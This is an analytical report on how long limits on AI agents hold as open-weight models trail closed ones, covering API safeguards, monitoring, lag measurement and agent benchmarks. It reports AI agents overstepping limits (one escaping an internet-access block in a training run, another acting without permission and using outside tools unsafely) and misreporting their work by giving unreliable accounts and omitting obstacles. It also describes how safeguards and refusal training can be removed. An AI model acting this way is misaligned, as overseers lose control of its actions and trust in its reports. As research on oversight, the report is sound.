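# How long limits on AI agents can hold when open-weight models are months behind

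## Closed interfaces, open weights and limits on agents

Some companies that develop large AI models keep them on their own computers and let customers send requests over the internet. Others publish the model as a file that anyone can download and run, which gives them less control over what people do with it. This difference matters especially for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer without a person approving each step. A developer that keeps its model in house can block customers from using it to break into a network, or can withhold the model altogether. How long such a limit remains useful depends largely on how soon people can download a model of similar ability.

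### Weights, interfaces and agents

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly small amount of code that applies them. To produce text, the code splits the input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs them through calculations in which the weights determine how much each part of the input counts. The result is a probability for every possible next token. The code picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Training is the long and expensive process of adjusting the weights until the output is good. In ordinary use the weights no longer change, so anyone with a copy of the file has everything the training produced.

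An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer this term to "open-source" because many developers who publish weights withhold the training data and much of the code. Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but this hardly matters for control, since the weights are enough to run the model and retrain it for other purposes. A closed model's weights stay with the developer or with hosts it licenses. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes a spectrum of access, from systems a company reserves for internal use to full publication of weights, data and code, and places the critical boundary where the weights become public.

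Customers use a closed model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the provider's servers. Each request contains text and a key that identifies the account. The servers run the model and send back text, but customers never receive the weights.

On its own, a model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a programmer puts it inside a scaffold (or harness), software that supplies tools, a memory and a loop. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a description of the tools, such as a command line or a browser. If the model's reply contains an instruction to use a tool, the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the record of the task and sends the record back for the next reply. This repeats until a reply marks the task as finished or the budget runs out. The budget can be large. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*,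 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) let an agent use up to 100 million tokens on a single simulated attack on a corporate network.

If the model is closed, each turn of that loop sends a request to the developer's servers, so the developer has many chances to stop a task it missed at the start. But the scaffold and the tools may run on the customer's machine, where the developer sees only what the scaffold sends.

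### One request on the developer's servers

Suppose a customer tells an agent to find an unknown flaw in a web browser and write a program that exploits it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has described many of the checks its servers would run on such a request.

The customer first needs an account. An ordinary one takes little effort to open, but according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), members of Daybreak, its programme for vetted security professionals, must verify their identity and sign legal attestations. Since September 2026, individual members have also had to use hardware security keys. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI by default accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber, its most specialised model, only from approved networks.

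The account comes with usage terms, which set out the uses the developer permits. The terms do not block anything by themselves, but they give the developer grounds to act later. Rate limits cap how many requests or tokens an account may use in a given period. They are mostly a way to share out capacity, but a cap that a person chatting never notices can slow down a customer who runs hundreds of agents at once.

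The text of the request then passes through classifiers, separate programs that score traffic for signs of misuse and can block it. With GPT-5.6, the generation before its current one, OpenAI added classifiers that work on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers in its calculations. Developers also train the model itself to refuse certain requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For accounts that OpenAI considers risky, the model refuses a wider range of requests.

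If the model begins the task, tool permissions can still restrict its actions. Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, has an auto-review mode that checks actions needing elevated permissions before they run and can block them. But OpenAI only "strongly encourages" Daybreak customers to switch from full-access mode to auto-review, so they can decline, and customers who write their own scaffold decide what its tools may do.

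OpenAI monitors the task as a whole, because a single step, such as listing the files in a folder, can be harmless even when the sequence amounts to a break-in. It runs classifiers over the model's reasoning and actions, and has widened the context they take in for high-risk users. When the monitor flags a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be asked to review the action. Over the API, the task stops. OpenAI concedes that this will sometimes halt legitimate work, including long agent tasks unrelated to security. Monitoring can also be slow. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September 2026 an agent in one of OpenAI's own training runs got round a block on internet access. The alert came after 15 minutes, and OpenAI took roughly two and a half hours to stop the run. This happened inside the company, so it is weak evidence about customer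 traffic, but it shows that a run can continue after an alert.

After the fact, the developer can still ban the account, and it can withdraw or alter the model for everyone. Both measures, like nearly everything above, depend on the traffic passing through one place, the API chokepoint.

### The same request on a downloaded copy

Now suppose the customer downloads an open-weight model of similar ability, runs it on rented or owned hardware and gives the agent the same instruction.

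| Control point | After the download |
|---|---|
| Account checks | Gone. The user needs no account to run the model |
| Usage terms | A licence remains, with little to enforce it |
| Rate limits | Gone. Only the user's hardware sets the pace |
| Classifiers | Gone, unless the user chooses to install some |
| Refusal training | Still in the weights, but the user can undo it |
| Tool permissions | The user alone sets them |
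| Monitoring | Gone. The developer sees no traffic |
| Bans | Gone. There is no access to take away |
| Withdrawal | Gone. Existing copies keep working |

Six of the nine points disappear and the other three remain in a weaker form. On licences, Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly forbade. Third-party hosts, companies that run models they did not develop, may apply some checks to users who rent the model, but those users can change hosts or download the model instead.

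Refusal training is the one technical barrier that stays with a model's weights when they are released, and OpenAI's figures suggest that refusals depend heavily on it. In August 2026 the company tested how often its models would comply with requests for advanced attack techniques, such as chains of exploits or ways past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model, completed 1.5% of them. The rate was 2.0% for customers in the Daybreak Blue tier, for whom OpenAI switches off the outer, system-level checks. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained further to refuse less, completed 95.0%. OpenAI designed the test to measure refusals, so the requests are presumably ones that the public model tends to decline, and the outer checks may well matter more against cleverer prompts. On these requests, though, almost all of the increase in compliance came from changing the weights. Anyone who holds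 a model's weights can change them, and AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse.

### Three kinds of autonomy limit

An autonomy limit is a developer's rule or technical barrier that keeps people from using its model for some unsupervised actions. A developer can decline to release a model, release it with some uses blocked, or release it only to selected customers. In September 2026 OpenAI did all three with closely related models, and the status of each had changed by mid-November.

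OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to launch in October. Internal tests found that the model was better at completing complex tasks but worse at keeping within the limits users set. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it would carry on with a task without asking for permission and sometimes turned to outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. It also gave less reliable accounts of what it had done. In Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explains that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on communication with the user. Part of the difficulty was that OpenAI had been training its models to give up less easily, and an agent that learns to get past obstacles can also get past the ones people put there on purpose.

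OpenAI's list of releases up to 4 November includes two smaller GPT-6.1 models but not GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI ended the wait itself by releasing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the new model is available to paying ChatGPT users and over the API. It seems doubtful that the original problem is fully solved, since OpenAI's safety documentation records that GPT-6.2 Astra leaves obstacles out of its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did.

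Blocking some uses is less drastic. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September, was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets risk thresholds and the safeguards for each. Critical means, roughly, that with suitable tools and access the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released it to the public. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version would help with defensive work, such as reviewing code for security holes, but not with writing exploits.

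OpenAI has since tightened that limit. In an internal test on recent flaws in the Chrome browser and its JavaScript engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by making the default refusals stricter, and Infobae reports that the company admitted the new model is less useful than the old one even for permitted security tasks.

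OpenAI gave a small group of "alpha testers" access to the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that these included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, but OpenAI would not name the companies. On 5 November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for authorised research into security flaws. It is available to selected customers of Daybreak Red, the programme's most permissive tier. Security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco already use it, and OpenAI plans to extend it to all approved Red customers within weeks. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reduces refusals only for a smaller group that it has approved within that tier.

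Holding a model back needs no API, only that nobody steals the weights, but it prevents the harmless uses along with the dangerous ones. A block on certain uses has to work against every customer, including those who spend weeks looking for a prompt that gets through. Selective release depends mostly on account checks, which is why OpenAI cares about security keys and approved networks. But all three limits apply only to OpenAI's models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report in which some security researchers complain that the restrictions on Daybreak Blue put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards stripped out.

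### Binding time

The binding time of an autonomy limit is how long it keeps preventing uses that would otherwise take place. If an open-weight model can already do what a developer blocks, the limit has a binding time of zero, however strictly the developer enforces it. A limit on something that nobody wants to do also has a binding time of zero.

Binding time can end in several ways. The developer may lift the limit, a rival may sell the same ability through its own API with fewer restrictions, or people may turn to an open-weight model, which is the case considered here. In that case, binding time depends mainly on the lag, the time between a closed model first reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. AISI put the lag at four to seven months for cyber skills in mid-2026. Binding time can differ from the lag, however. A developer may impose a limit some time after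 its model acquires the ability, which shortens the binding time. Once the open-weight model appears, someone still has to fit it into a scaffold, find the hardware and pay the running costs, which lengthens it.

How long a limit holds also differs from one person to the next. Zhang sorts potential attackers by technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. A well-funded group with its own servers might switch to an open-weight model within days of its release, while a lone amateur who depends on a polished commercial product might not switch for a year. The same limit can therefore still restrict the amateur long after it has stopped restricting the group.

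## How far behind open-weight models are

Estimates of the lag published in 2026 range from about two months to about ten. Some of that spread reflects uncertainty about how good the models are. Much of it comes from which tests are used and which closed model's release the lag is measured from, so two people can report lags several months apart for the same open-weight model.

### How a lag is measured

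On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before it answers. It set new highs on several benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which matched several of those scores. The lag in this case was 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

To apply the method more widely, a researcher marks a series of thresholds on a benchmark, usually one for every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. An open-weight model that improves a lot on earlier ones can cross several thresholds at once, and the lags at those thresholds may differ greatly. Luck also affects the results, because the first model to cross a threshold is often one that happened to do well in that test.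 Testers usually run more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross early.

Whether R1 caught up with o1-preview depends on the test. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that R1 did not catch up with the closed reasoning models on WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Eleven months after o1-preview, open-weight models had still not matched the advance that it and its successor, o1, had brought on that benchmark.

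People also use "lag" for two quantities. The backward-looking lag is the time since a closed model first reached the level of today's best open-weight model. The forward-looking lag is the time until an open-weight model matches today's best closed model. C(t) is the highest score of any closed model released by date t, and O(t) is the highest score of any open-weight model released by then.

- Backward-looking lag on date t: t − s, where s is the first date on which C(s) was at least as high as O(t).
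- Forward-looking lag from date s: t − s, where t is the first date on which O(t) is at least as high as C(s).

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the difference between backward-looking and forward-looking lag. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model on the index it uses was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368, and the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337. A closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had already reached 337 on 1 September, so the backward-looking lag was 93 days. The forward-looking lag is the time an open-weight model will need to reach 368, which nobody could know in December.

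Estimating the forward-looking lag from recent closed models that open-weight models have already matched gives too low an average, because it leaves out the recent models that take longer to match. For example, a closed model released in September that takes a year to match will not enter the average until the following September. Counting backwards from the open-weight model's release avoids this error, because every such count is complete on the day it is made.

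The forward-looking lag is the one that matters for a limit on agents. The backward-looking lag can stand in for it only if open-weight developers stay about as far behind as they have been.

The backward-looking lag also grows by one day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November and 93 days a month later, although neither model had changed. A figure for the day of release is therefore the lag at its lowest, and an average over all days will be higher.

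### How many tests become one score

Comparing models across several years requires a common scale, since the tests keep changing. A benchmark that separated models well in 2023 may be too easy for all of them in 2026, and few models from 2023 ever took the tests of 2026. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, solves this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. In a common version, a model with ability θ that takes a test with difficulty b has an expected score of

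1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a describes how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the test gets half marks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an easy test has difficulty 140, a hard one has difficulty 160, and a is 0.1 for both. A model with ability 150 should score about 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. A model with ability 158 should score about 86% and 45%. Anyone who knows the difficulties can place a new model on the scale from its result on either test. Nobody knows the difficulties beforehand, so a program searches for the abilities and difficulties that together best reproduce all the known scores. Models that took both old and new tests make it possible to put all the tests on the same scale.

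Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, applies this idea in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into one score for each model. Raschka instead uses the Progress Index. Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* describes it as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the company's own evaluations. He chose it because Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests in its better-known Intelligence Index, which makes scores from different versions hard to compare.

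The numbers on such scales are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. Epoch AI sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Other gaps between models can still change when Epoch adds new results and refits the index. OpenAI's o3 was almost 6 points below GPT-5 in the October 2025 table, but less than 3 points below it by May 2026. A gap of 7 points in one edition is therefore not necessarily smaller than a gap of 8 in the next.

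Using a single score also means assuming that models differ mainly in overall strength. If an open-weight model matches a closed one in mathematics but is far behind in another subject, the index puts the gap somewhere in between, which may not describe either subject well. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argues against averaging across evaluations because an average can hide one result that is very different from the others. This matters for limits on agents because a developer usually blocks one kind of use and has little interest in the average.

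### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, the usual estimate was that open-weight models were a year behind closed ones. TIME reported on an Epoch study whose lead researcher, Ben Cottier, said the best open model was on a par with closed ones "but with a lag of about one year". His team's example was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. It matched the abilities of the first version of GPT-4, which had come out about 16 months earlier.

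Other early comparisons used percentage points. Early in 2025 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's o1 had beaten Phi-4, the best downloadable model when o1 came out, by 20 points on a test of graduate-level science and 29 on a test of hard mathematics. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, still uses percentage points. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla put the average closed lead at 8.04 points in January 2024, 0.5 that August, almost nothing in February 2025 and 3.3 in July 2026. These figures are hard to convert into time, because when both kinds of model get nearly everything right, the gap in points is small however many months separate them.

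In October 2025 Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models took to match the best closed models at each score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The average lag since January 2023 was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch rounded the average to three months in its headline. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the remaining difference in scores was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for example, counted as level with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

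Epoch AI changed its procedure for May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it resampled the benchmark results many times, refitted the index each time, and treated the two models as level if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the runs. This rule is generous, since a model can lose 95% of the comparisons and still count as having caught up. It gave an average lag of four months. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher best estimate, the lag rose to six months.

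Epoch notes that four months is slightly more than its earlier figure, but this is weak evidence that the lag has grown. The earlier figure averages the lag across levels of ability and covers almost three years, while the new one averages it across days and covers five months. Four months is also well within the interval Epoch gave in October.

Counting threshold crossings gives longer lags. Across 17 benchmarks and about 110 crossings, open-weight models in mid-2026 were roughly four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, where outsiders cannot see the questions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind. It also found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

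METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open-weight models lag by 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. The length of task doubled every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in less than a year, which seems more a reason to distrust the trends than a forecast to plan around. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described Mozilla's report as partly advocacy.

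Raschka finds some of the shortest lags. For each open-weight model, he takes the day its weights were released and looks for an earlier, publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. On release, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. But Amazon's Ergo, released at the start of December 2026, was 175 days behind, so not every open-weight developer is close. *How far behind is open-source AI?* does a similar calculation with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. By June 2026, only 23 of the 324 open-weight models it tracked had beaten every earlier open-weight model. The latest of these, GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind.

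Individual judgements about Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, fall in the middle. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimates that the model cut the lag from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. *On Kimi K3* puts the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and says it probably does better on benchmarks than in practical use. It adds that the lag is shorter than before but "the months are denser now", meaning that closed models improve more in each month. A short lag in 2026 can therefore mean as large a gap in ability as a longer one did in 2024.

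Another approach is to choose a level of ability that matters in practice and ask when open-weight models reached it. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that the research firm RedMonk did this for the level at which models become good enough for everyday work. Using the Claude and ChatGPT models of November 2025 as a guide, RedMonk judged that open-weight models reached that level in April 2026, or by July at the latest, a lag of five to eight months. RedMonk's choice of level is subjective, but the method suits autonomy limits well because a developer that blocks agents from some task also has a particular level of ability in mind.

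The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months in cybersecurity.

### Why the same model gets different lags

Estimates of the lag differ even for a single open-weight model. The table gives a short and a long estimate for each of five models.

| Open-weight model | Shorter estimate | Longer estimate |
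|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Raschka: 71 days | TIME, on Epoch's study: 16 months |
| DeepSeek V3 | SemiAnalysis: level with GPT-4o, 7.5 months older | *How far behind is open-source AI?*: level with Claude 3 Opus, 9.8 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | *How far behind is open-source AI?*: level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2.2 months older | CAISI: about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | *How far behind is open-source AI?*: level with GPT-5.4, 3.4 months older | CAISI: level with GPT-5.2, about 6 months older |
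| Kimi K3 | Raschka: 95 days | *On Kimi K3*: 6 months, as a median guess |

The two estimates that differ most, 16 months and 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, barely conflict because they measure different lags. The 16 months are a forward-looking lag, counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023 until an open-weight model reached its level of ability. Raschka's 71 days are a backward-looking lag, counted from Llama's release on 23 July 2024 back to 13 May, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, apparently the first closed model to score as high as Llama did. Both periods end with Llama's release because it surpassed GPT-4 and came close to GPT-4o.

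Epoch AI's later scores support this reading. In its October 2025 table, Llama 3.1 405B has 128.05 points and GPT-4o has 128.42. If statistical ties count as matches, as Epoch allows, the lag disappears, because Llama was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, rates Llama lower. On its own set of four benchmarks, Llama only caught up with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4o kept its lead until DeepSeek V3 appeared in December 2024.

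We can't tell how long a particular limit lasted from the age of the model that the best open-weight model most closely matches. If a developer had blocked some use of GPT-4 in March 2023 because no earlier model was capable of it, that limit could have held for 16 months, going by Epoch's early account. A limit imposed in May 2024 on something only GPT-4o could do might have held for little more than two months. Llama would have ended both at about the same time.

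Epoch's figures for May 2026 are also hard to reconcile. Epoch puts the lag at four months and the average gap at 8 points, which it compares to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. But OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, on 7 August 2025 and 23 April 2026.

Kimi K2.6 shows how the measured lag depends on when the count starts. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, more than eight months after GPT-5, and it scored 151.6, just above GPT-5's 150. But GPT-5 stayed at or near the top of the index for some time, and closed models moved clearly beyond K2.6's level only when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, on 18 November 2025. Epoch counts from when closed models pull ahead, so by a strict comparison K2.6 was about five months behind on release.

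Allowing for ties shortens the lag further. K2.6's score has an uncertainty range of about 148 to 159, which overlaps with the ranges for Gemini 3 Pro and the GPT-5.2 models that followed in December. If Epoch's test counts K2.6 as level with all of them, the lag is measured from 5 February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models, and falls to about two and a half months at K2.6's release. The 8-point gap, however, is the difference between two best estimates, with no allowance for ties. It should be paired with Epoch's strict figure of six months, because pairing it with the four-month figure makes the closed models' lead look shorter in time than it is in ability.

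### Public tests, private tests and hosts

Open-weight models lag almost twice as far on private tests as on public ones. The lag was measured the same way for both, so the choice of measure can't explain the difference. The most obvious possible cause is contamination, where a public test's questions end up in a model's training data, by accident or because a developer wants a good score. Even without copying the questions, a developer can keep adjusting a model until it does well on a known test. Epoch AI warns that its own estimate of the lag may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and their developers may tune them more heavily for public ones. Interconnects mentions many complaints of this kind about Alibaba's Qwen 3.5.

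Private tests have their own bias against open-weight models. To keep the questions secret, testers often use a third-party host that promises not to store data instead of the developer's API. Some hosts run models with bugs or poor settings that make the answers worse, and the difference can be too small for testers to notice. Developers of closed models may also have had an advantage on particular private tests. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the questions of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have passed through companies' APIs.

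The private figure is still probably the better guide to what people can do with an agent, since real tasks rarely appear in benchmarks. A determined user can also avoid bad hosting by trying several hosts or running the weights directly, so their lag may be a little shorter than eight to ten months. Together with CAISI's results and Epoch's strict count, this suggests a general lag of about six to eight months for the first half of 2026. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro seem to have shortened the lag since then, but it is unclear by how much, because the evidence comes mostly from indices that include public tests and from individual judgement.

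It is also unclear whether the lag has grown or shrunk over the longer run. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, it peaked at almost ten months in December 2024 with DeepSeek V3 and has since shrunk to between two and three and a half months. The two starting points are less than four weeks apart, but a trend that begins with V3, an ordinary language model, will look very different from one that begins with R1, which was trained to reason at length.

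Epoch AI has found that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range from four to 14. This differs from the lag of open-weight models because it leaves out Llama, which is American, and includes Chinese models whose developers keep the weights private. People sometimes treat the two as the same, since most of the best open-weight models now come from China.

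### Announcements, weights and unreleased models

A model can be announced before people can download its weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 July. That day, Willison (2026), a software developer who follows new models closely, noted that seven providers were already offering the model on one marketplace. Raschka's figure of 95 days fits a count from the release of GPT-5.5 to 27 July, while a count to the announcement would give 84 days. During the 11 days between the two dates, users presumably still depended on Moonshot's own service, so K3 was not yet an open-weight model for the purposes of control.

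An eleven-day wait makes little difference, but other developers have taken much longer. @IT reports RedMonk's finding that the wait between a model's announcement and the release of its weights is growing overall, and that the reasons for it have shifted from safety reviews to commercial ones. Meta released Llama 2's weights the day it announced the model, but took 96 days to release Llama 3.1's. Estimates that count only the time until the announcement will increasingly understate how long people have to wait for the weights.

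The measured lag also depends on which date is used for the closed model. OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so measuring from the release gives a lag almost four months shorter than measuring from the presentation. Epoch AI cites this as another reason its estimate may be too low, since leading developers do not always release their most capable models and Epoch AI can only score models with enough public results.

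This omission is serious for the limits that developers now set. None of the lag measurements described here could start from GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI withheld it. If an open-weight model eventually matches a withheld one, the public figures will show how long it trailed the closed models that customers could buy, but the withheld model may have had the ability months earlier.

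## How well open-weight models work as agents

Most measurements of how far open-weight models lag come from tests in which a model answers a question or finishes a short task. Limits on agents matter most for longer work, where a model makes hundreds of decisions before anyone looks at the result. Open-weight models tend to be further behind on that kind of work, but how much further depends heavily on the test.

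### What long tasks demand

An agent's instructions to its scaffold, called tool calls, have to name a tool and give the inputs it needs. If the model gets the name wrong or leaves out an input, the scaffold can't carry out the call. If the call works, the model still has to read the result correctly and notice when something has gone wrong. It also has to remember its goal and what it has already tried while the record of the task grows to hundreds of pages. That record has to fit into the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, and a model can lose track of details well before the window is full.

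Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, its chance of success is 37% for 100 steps and 5% for 300. At 99.5% per step, the chances are 61% and 22%. The second model is more than four times as likely to finish the 300-step task, even though a test of one-step questions would barely distinguish the two.

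The formula also gives the longest task a model has an even chance of finishing. That is 69 steps for the model with 99% reliability and 138 for the one with 99.5%, so halving the error rate doubles the length. A model that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but notices and repairs half of those mistakes does as well as one that makes half as many. In real tasks, some steps are much harder than others, and a mistake often causes only a delay. Still, this is a good reason to expect two models with similar scores on question-answering tests to differ more as agents.

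### What each family added

In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, which had a context window of 128,000 tokens and was trained to call tools such as a search engine and a code interpreter. That was enough to build simple agents.

DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, was much better at hard questions but little better as an agent. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) found it capable at mathematics and programming questions, but when given tools it sometimes called functions incorrectly, invented the results of calls or failed to follow instructions. In a later comparison by CAISI, R1 nearly matched GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge (87.5% against 89.8%), but scored far lower on SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix reported faults in real software (25.4% against 63.0%).

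DeepSeek's models quickly improved as agents. The revised R1 of May 2025 scored 44.6% on the software test and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 54.8%, while their knowledge scores barely changed. Alibaba also added coding models designed for agent work to its Qwen family in 2025.

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. It built the model as an agent from the start, training it to alternate between reasoning and calling tools. Moonshot claimed that the model's tool use stayed stable over 200 to 300 consecutive calls (Willison, 2025). According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, considered it one of the first open-weight models able to do this. Artificial Analysis (2025) credited such progress to reinforcement learning, in which a developer lets the model attempt tasks and adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that succeed.

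K2 Thinking was still worse at agent tasks than at answering questions. In CAISI's tests, it beat Claude Opus 4, a closed model from May 2025, by five points on graduate-level science questions. It trailed Opus 4 by more than ten points on SWE-bench Verified and by 16 on CVE-Bench, which measures how well models can attack software with known security flaws.

The models of 2026 can fit much more of a task in their context windows. WinBuzzer's *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, released in June, has a context window of a million tokens, four times K2 Thinking's and about eight times Llama 3.1's. Kimi K3, announced in July, has a window of the same size, and Moonshot designed it for long jobs. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* gives as examples web research over hundreds of queries and tasks that the model carries through to a finished file.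 DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, stands out more for its low price than for its ability as an agent.

Z.ai strengthened its models' security skills with GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August, it said it would delay the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) called it surprising that such a small model could match the leading public American ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November and is the strongest open-weight model on general indices, but most of the independent agent tests described here predate it.

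### Time horizons

METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete half the time. To measure it, METR times skilled people on each task, runs the agent on it six times, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time people needed. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

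METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports a time horizon of 30 minutes for DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024. R1, released less than a month later, reached 35 minutes. Training a model to reason at length had greatly improved DeepSeek's results in mathematics, but the five-minute gain in time horizon was too small to mean much. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, reached about 110 minutes.

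Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of just under an hour at a 50% success rate. This was about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier. GPT-5, released three months before K2 Thinking, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. At an 80% success rate, K2 Thinking's horizon fell to about 15 minutes. That figure is a better guide to what people could leave the model to do alone, since few would hand over a task it fails half the time.

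The list of updates in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes DeepSeek V3 and R1, several Qwen models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and K2 Thinking. By September 2026 it had nothing for later open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. It also lacked some closed models, including GPT-5.5. METR says it has limited capacity and tends to prioritize evaluations that people use to assess the risks of autonomous AI. Finding a suitable host for each open-weight model adds to the work.

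This weakens Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag, which comes from these time horizons. If Mozilla used only published measurements, its trend for open-weight models is based on a few points, the last of which was more than eight months behind.

New measurements would help, but they might not settle how far behind the latest open-weight models are. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, to 31. It still considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable, and by May at least one closed model had reached that range.

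### Questions and agent tasks compared

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives results for the same models on both questions and agent tasks. It covers science, mathematics, programming and security. The table gives some of the results, in per cent.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
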